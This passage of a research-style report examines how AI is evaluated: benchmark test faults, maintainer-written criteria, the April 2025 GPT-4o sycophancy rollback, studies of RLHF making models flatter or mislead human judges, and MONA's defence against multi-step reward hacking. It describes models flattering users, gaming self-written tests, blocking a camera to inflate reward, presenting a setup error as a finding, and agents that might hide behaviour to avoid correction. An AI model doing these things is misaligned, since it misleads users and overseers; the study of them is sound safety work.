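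METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. Maintainers reviewed the code without the projects' automatic checks, so they had to find some problems that a program would normally catch. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind those of late 2026. The study is therefore better evidence of how tests and maintainers differ than of how many changes today's agents could get accepted.

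### Tests that reject correct code

The study counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes across 27 tasks and found a valid solution for only one task. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of all failing changes, the corrected gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. So faulty tests could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

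Other audits found more of these faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and mentions an estimated error rate of 5–10%, even though three developers from a pool of 93 had checked each task when the benchmark was created. An agent can restructure code sensibly and still fail because it renamed a function that the tests call by its old name. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a useful signal, because many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems during training.

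At that point the company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed the same tasks, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, they could not find faults the filter had missed.

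Some tests rejected good work because they required details that the task description never mentioned. Others covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work through. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%.

Errors of both kinds make a score hard to interpret. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. The best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were weak or because the models' solutions happened to match the undisclosed details. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

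The engineers overrode the measure here too, but they judged the tests instead of the agents' submissions. This is a more efficient use of expert time than having a maintainer accept a good change despite a failed test, which corrects only one result, because finding a faulty test can correct the score of every model that attempts the task.

### Building maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has gone further and asked maintainers to write the measure. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects worked on the first version of FrontierCode, its benchmark that includes the LOG_WARNING task. Lu and colleagues released it in June 2026 with 150 tasks.

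A program can check many of a maintainer's objections. For example, the benchmark checks whether an agent has written useful tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail because the fault is still there. Another check limits which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model adapts the tests to each solution before they run, so that good solutions aren't rejected over a function's name or the wording of an error message. This addresses the excessive strictness that OpenAI's engineers found.

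Each task's author then tries to defeat the criteria, first with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution that might pass, and then with a valid but unusual one that might fail. The author must also write four solutions of different quality and confirm that their scores spread across the range from 0 to 100%. People often misstate how they weigh things, as faculty members did when they assigned salaries to colleagues, and these exercises make the author compare the written criteria with actual code. Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. But that figure comes from their own analysis, and the steps mostly check a task against the standards of the people who built it. A more demanding test would have other maintainers judge new solutions without seeing the scores.

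Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses 55% more projects and 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Failing any one blocking criterion can reduce a score to zero. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a programmer should infer from the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, a thorough agent fixes both.

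| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

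In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores, and probably higher, because a change that meets every blocking criterion still loses points for lesser faults.

The new version separates the models much more clearly. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had presented the 50.0% scored by SWE-2, Cognition's own model, as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1. SWE-2 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.6 points on the old version and trails it by 21.6 on the new one. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 is about the same on both versions, 5.8 and 6.2 points. This suggests that the gain from that training carried over to the new tasks and did not come from tuning the model to Cognition's own benchmark.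 The lower scores across the table could come from larger tasks or stricter criteria, since both changed at once.

In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition says that its reviews often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and that in one case an AI agent found a security hole, which the company reported to the project. Maintainers may therefore have been right to turn down some of the 15 merged human changes they rejected in METR's study, in which case METR's 68% baseline reflects a real difference in quality as well as noise.

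Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check FrontierCode because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep models from learning the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

### Level on an index, 17 points apart by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with human grading on its own work, which includes coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards the group applies to its employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the two models also had similar scores, 164 and 166, on the group's index, which combines many benchmarks.

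A month later the two kinds of evidence diverged. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer versions of both models, which were again roughly level on the index. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

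An organisation choosing between these two models for similar work would have missed this difference if it had looked only at the index. But the average covers few tasks, so one or two could account for much of the 17 points. The graders also applied one organisation's standards, including its preferences for charts, and another employer might rank the models differently. This isn't a problem for Epoch AI itself, because its staff would have to use the work.

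The October round gives examples of what graders could notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in the group's style and given many examples to follow, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. They also warn that 65% does not mean models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since models may have met the easier criteria first and an employee's work at that level would go back for revision.

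### Which verdicts can become checks

A developer could write checks for most of the faults that METR's first study found in agents' work. Programs already detect formatting errors, and a language model can look for missing documentation. Running an agent's tests on the old code exposes useless tests, because they pass even without the agent's change. Once the score includes these checks, a maintainer who rejects a change for these faults alone adds no information to it.

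A check on GPT-6 Astra's experiment would be equally simple, since a program can count the runs that return no answer. But someone first had to read the report and see that the finding came from a mistake in the set-up. Sawyer recommended a similar division of labour between clinicians and formulas.

Writing criteria to grade a task saves time only if the task is attempted often. The criterion that every line of a warning must go through LOG_WARNING helps to grade every attempt at that task, but no attempt at any other. Suppose a maintainer can review a change in 20 minutes, or spend 40 hours writing criteria for the task. The criteria save time only after 120 attempts. A benchmark reaches that number with eight models that each make five attempts at each of three levels of effort. Artificial Analysis now runs its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 for its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks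 & Leaderboard*, with 132 tasks and three attempts per task, and needs no maintainer to judge the results. Training can involve even more attempts, which makes such criteria attractive as rewards. An ordinary project, however, usually needs each change only once, so its maintainers will do better to read the code.

Some principles, such as fixing every instance of a bug, apply to many tasks, but someone still has to find the other instances in each new case. An AI reviewer can do some of this, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to keep people involved in deciding what counts as good. People also have to look for faults that the existing criteria do not cover, especially once agents have learned to meet those criteria literally without serving their purpose.

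Human judgment can become unnecessary for a task when the output is good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For open-source code, METR expects that projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of it. Agents may need less documentation than people do, or different kinds. The same maintainers would then be willing to merge code that fails criteria written in 2026.

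## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: expert testers overruled by user ratings

People who rate a chatbot's answer usually don't have to deal with it afterward, as a maintainer does after accepting bad code. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users responded well to the new version in a trial, even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was wrong with it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants even when it is false or unwise.

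### A reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. Staff test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model. That model learns from several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and answers that users like. The relative weights of these rewards shape its behaviour.

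The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how such changes can add up. Suppose the combined reward gives a flattering answer 0.4 points less than an honest one, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.25. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.15 less and training discourages flattery, but with both it scores 0.1 more and training encourages it. A team that tested the changes one at a time would miss the reversal.

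Who gives the rating also matters. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has just described their own business plan wants to hear that it is good, while a hired evaluator reading the same conversation has less reason to care whether the plan is praised.

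### The decision to launch

OpenAI checked the new model in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and separate safety tests. Internal experts talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old one.

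Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no evaluation used in release decisions measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and launched the model.

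Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that won the A/B test was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

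Both accounts may be right if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not record it as a formal test result. The difference matters because a company can test for a fault that someone has named. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so a specific warning could have led to a quick check before launch. With only a feeling that the model was off, OpenAI had to either trust the testers or ignore them.

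The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, run an early trial with volunteers.

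### Quick clicks and considered impressions

In a post with the same title as OpenAI's, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. But a thumbs-up is also a holistic judgment, so the episode was not simply a case of measurement overriding judgment. Much of the evidence for the update consisted of many people's instant reactions, while the evidence against it was the considered impression of a few.

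OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and collecting more ratings would not have removed that bias because users share it. The testers were few, but they could detect flattery that a user could not. A user who sees the model praise one business plan may reasonably think the plan deserves it, while a tester who submits twenty plans, half of them bad, can see that the model praises them all.

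The usage figures were also a doubtful proxy for the real goal. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Even so, more frequent visits alone cannot show that a new version is good for people.

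An average can also hide a serious fault in a minority of conversations. Lambert wonders whether the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If 95% of conversations improve by one point and 5% get worse by ten, the average still rises by 0.45 points. Even if every user rated honestly, the average would then support the launch, and only someone who looked at the bad 5% separately would object.

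### After the rollback

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and responded better to people in distress. Many users found it cold, and their backlash led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. These users had had months to get to know GPT-4o, so their preference for a warm and agreeable chatbot was not just a result of careless clicks, and asking users to think for longer would not necessarily remove it.

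The commercial pressure to follow users' reactions continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) explains that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations. Training on such signals had greatly increased daily use, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. But according to a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The increase in daily use was therefore poor evidence of a more capable model.

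Outsiders cannot easily tell whether release decisions have changed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) noted that OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. By August 2026 the company had shifted its public attention to the safety of AI agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* quotes Altman as telling TIME that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which testers' impressions alone stopped a launch.

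### How often is a tester's unease right?

Meehl would have asked how often such warnings prove correct. The GPT-4o update is famous because it went wrong, and companies don't publish explanations of models that felt odd to testers but turned out to be fine. Lambert says that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Programmers complained about strange behaviour in Claude 3.7, but Lambert considers its faults minor.

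Suppose that one in ten candidate versions has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty versions and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 versions, they would correctly warn about eight and wrongly warn about 18, so only 31% of their warnings would be right. Blocking every version they warn about is still worthwhile if a bad launch does more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much harm as an unnecessary delay. If the testers feel uneasy about half of the sound versions, they wrongly warn about 45, and a bad launch has to do more than 5.6 times as much harm.

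A bad ChatGPT launch can do serious harm because so many people use it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the episode, put the number of users at 500 million a week. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody has tied these cases to the April update specifically, but they suggest that delaying a launch by a week or two would often do much less harm than a bad launch. This argument concerns only the harm from each kind of mistake, and it doesn't make a tester's unease any more reliable.

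A log of warnings and results could show how reliable the testers' judgment is. As in the audit of evaluators, testers would give their verdicts blind, and the later check on those verdicts would be chosen in advance. Each tester would record the probability that a version has a serious fault, name the suspected fault if possible, and save the conversations that caused concern. For the later check, an outside panel could read a random sample of conversations from every version after 60 days, without knowing which versions had prompted warnings.

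Nobody sees what a blocked version would have done if released, just as nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done. If the suspected fault is not dangerous, OpenAI could let volunteers use some blocked versions and have the panel read those conversations too. It could also occasionally give testers the current model under a new name. Any new fault they report must be a false alarm, because the model has not changed.

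The main problem would be collecting enough cases. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even if testers objected to every one, collecting 20 warnings would take about four years. If six of those 20 proved right, the true share of correct warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The log of testers' warnings should therefore include the many candidates that never reach the public and old versions whose faults are already known. It should also separate specific warnings from vague ones. If specific warnings prove right much more often, the company could delay a launch until it has tested for the named fault, and respond to a vague warning by looking for a specific fault.

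### How training amplifies agreement

There is also evidence beyond this one product failure that training on ratings can produce flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when this happens for prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. Ideal training, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

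Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief with probability p, and every agreeing answer earns g points more than every answer that corrects the user. After training, the probability of agreement is

p e^(βg) / (p e^(βg) + 1 − p)

If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, βg = 1 raises that to 40% and βg = 2 raises it to 65%. If it agreed only 1% of the time, βg = 1 raises that to 2.7%. Training can change a model that wavers much more than one that is sure of the facts, because the sure model has little agreement to amplify.

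When rewards vary within the two groups of answers, training increases agreement if the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. When the pressure is weak (small β), the group with the higher average reward usually has the higher average of e^(βr) too. When it is strong (large β), a few answers with very high rewards can determine which group's average is higher. Suppose corrections all earn 0.5 points, while 90% of agreeing answers earn nothing and 10% earn 3 points. Agreeing answers earn only 0.3 on average, so light training with β = 0.2 reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. With β = 1, agreement rises to 31%. A short trial can therefore make a reward look safe when longer training on it would produce a model that flatters users.

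Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is easier for a factual claim than for a hopeful business plan.

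### More approval without more correct answers

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models from 2023 and early 2024 on rewards designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long text was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model produced an answer.

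The reading task used two rewards, one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such texts and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
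|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the readers were less accurate than random guessing. Effort did not fall, since the readers used the full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be fooled in the same way, so expert testers may also be misled by a model trained to win approval.

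Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In an ICLR Blogposts article, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that the program had cut the texts so short during training that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the correct answer. The reward model never saw the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

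They then repeated the training with the general-preference reward, giving both models the full text and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two settings, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who said they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long document either.

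The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what well-built training does. Together, the two experiments suggest that rewarding approval can improve correctness when the judge has the evidence to check an answer, but may teach a model only to sound right when the judge does not. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish hired evaluators from ordinary users, and accept that training on users' feedback has caused real products to mislead people. A user who asks whether to leave a partner or quit a job often cannot check the answer when they receive it.

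### Ratings after the consequences

Developers could instead ask for a rating once the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. A buyer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a particular screen resolution, and only the assistant can see which products have it. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen what the buyer got. A larger language model was the evaluator during training.

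Two hundred real people then tried the assistants. Each person rated the conversation, decided whether to buy, learned whether the purchase met the requirement and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret. The benefit in the table is 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

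| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equally good, but on average the first left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with the benefit people received only for the second assistant.

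An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can raise that expectation by promising too much. The later rating depends on an outcome that the assistant's words cannot change. In training, a language model also simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the user.

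Most questions people bring to a chatbot are harder to follow up than a purchase, because the consequences may take years to appear and the user may never recognize them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automatic classifier picked out conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

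Ratings were well below average where users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written for them and then regretting it. This is partly because expressions of regret helped to identify these cases. But ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because those users did not know it was false. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they cannot be used to tell whether the same people would have preferred a more careful answer.

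Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the model neither favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor did much to filter them out. Delayed feedback can correct advice that disappoints the person who followed it, but somebody else has to check advice that leaves the person with a false belief they are happy to keep.

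## Rewarding approved plans instead of results

Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant served buyers better when its training used ratings that came after the purchase. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should learn from consequences much more generally, because a system cannot get far beyond human knowledge while people's opinions of its actions determine its reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes almost the opposite, a method that rewards each step by an overseer's forecast of its usefulness and never by its actual result.

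### The ceiling on human judgment

Silver and Sutton argue that an expert who decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its effects, which they call prejudgement, usually limits what an agent can achieve. Suppose an agent can follow a familiar strategy worth 7 points or a strange one worth 10, and the expert scores them 7 and 4. The more the agent trains on the expert's scores, the less often it will choose the better strategy.

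Rewarding approved plans limits a system to strategies that its evaluators can recognize as good. People can often recognize better work than they can produce, as Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with summaries showed, but training will not find a better strategy if the evaluator cannot recognize it as better.

Silver and Sutton want to use "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals from the agent's environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from the measured strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards if they give their verdict after the consequences, as when someone reports whether a cake tasted good or a headache got better.

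No single signal covers everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest having a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of signals. The agent maximizes this reward while a slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied.

Suppose a fitness assistant is choosing between two plans. Plan A raises the user's activity by 2 units and lowers sleep by 1, while plan B raises activity by 1 and sleep by 0.5. With a weight of 1 on activity and 0.5 on sleep, plan A scores 1.5 and plan B scores 1.25. If the user complains of tiredness and the weight on sleep rises to 1, plan A scores 1 and plan B scores 1.5. The user has corrected the assistant without judging either plan, and the new weights apply to every later plan.

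A grounded signal can still be the wrong one. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, exam results and likes. The hospital score that underestimated Black patients' needs also predicted a real consequence, medical costs. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether users notice such faults and can correct them through feedback.

### Games and computer-checked proofs

Board games provide the best evidence that a system can find strategies people would have rejected. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, discovered new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play.

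In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so correctness doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

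People still decide which problems are worth solving and whether the formal statement matches what they mean. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizes it but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, a system can prove the formal version in one line and earn the full reward. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is worthless, much as code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. A person has to check the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof and needs checking only once, however many proofs the system attempts.

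In these examples, the reward is the goal or very close to it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not progress to open-ended ones. They expect the abundance of real-world signals to make that progress possible, but success in games and proofs cannot show that it will.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning agents of this kind, agrees that future AI systems will learn mainly from experience and will probably need long-term goals. But he thinks the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved, because developers would still not know what reward and training would make a powerful agent try to do what they intend.

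The main objection is that no choice of weights would be safe. Byrnes argues that every combination of such reward signals would lead a sufficiently capable agent to behave dangerously, however cleverly the combination was chosen. For example, an agent that maximized a person's fitness by any available means might force the person to exercise. If the reward also included the person's reported satisfaction, the agent could gain by pressuring or deceiving the person into reporting it. Byrnes supports the claim with examples rather than a proof. If some combinations were safe, it might be possible to find them using user feedback.

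Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection and argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, as they change a target when they see others gaming it. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while, which could give developers false confidence. An agent that plans well enough will foresee the correction and try to avoid it, perhaps by hiding the behaviour that would prompt it. Correction would then fail with the most capable agents, which can do the most harm.

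Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because such agents choose plans by a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good. The refusal is sensible, but it shows that a learner's aims can differ from its reward, which makes those aims hard for a programmer to predict.

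Silver and Sutton concede that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that adjusting the reward does not guarantee alignment. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and real-world experiments take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. Byrnes's argument is about future agents that get nearly all their motives from reinforcement learning. Today's language models learn much of their behaviour from human text, which Byrnes considers mildly reassuring.

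### How MONA removes credit for later rewards

Like Silver, Farquhar and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, but they see danger in strategies that people don't understand. When such a strategy earns a high reward, people may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant, like AlphaGo's move, or exploits a flaw in the reward.

They focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two actions are necessary for the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Each action may look harmless, so an overseer can miss the hack even while watching every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses action a_i in situation s_i to maximize

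r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ]

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An early action gets credit for all the later rewards it makes possible, including a reward for cheating.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It maximizes only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

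where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

Suppose an agent has to write ten tests for a program that recognizes prime numbers, and then write the program. It can write thorough tests, which include both primes and other numbers, or easy ones, which include only primes. All the tests are correct, so either set earns 1 point. The agent's honest attempt at the program passes 60% of the thorough tests, while a program that always answers "yes" passes all of the easy ones. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the program's score to the tests' score, which gives the thorough tests a total of 1.6 and the easy ones 2, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA gives both sets 1 point, so it doesn't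 favour the easy ones.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. The model received a programming problem in ordinary language, wrote tests and then wrote code. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned points for the share of the first model's own tests that it passed.

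Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the choice of tests. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes producing a set in which every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent wrote better code despite its lower measured reward, so a developer who compared the two agents by reward would have picked the wrong one.

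The agents trained with MONA also tried such hacks, but the training did not reinforce them. The overseer did not have to recognize them, because the scores for the tests ignored coverage. This is MONA's main advantage over the usual remedy, in which developers notice a hack and change the reward to discourage it.

The experiment had only two steps. The model was also too good at the problems to leave much room for training, so the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt changed how the model explored. MONA also can't prevent a hack that needs only one step, such as writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

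### Boxes in front of a camera

The researchers studied longer plans in a simple grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the task ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. An intended solution that takes 6 steps would earn 0.94 points, while a hack that takes 20 steps would earn 1.80.

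To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how valuable each position would be to an agent following the intended plan. Blocking the camera doesn't help with that plan, so it earns no approval. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while an agent that took enough later rewards into account blocked the camera.

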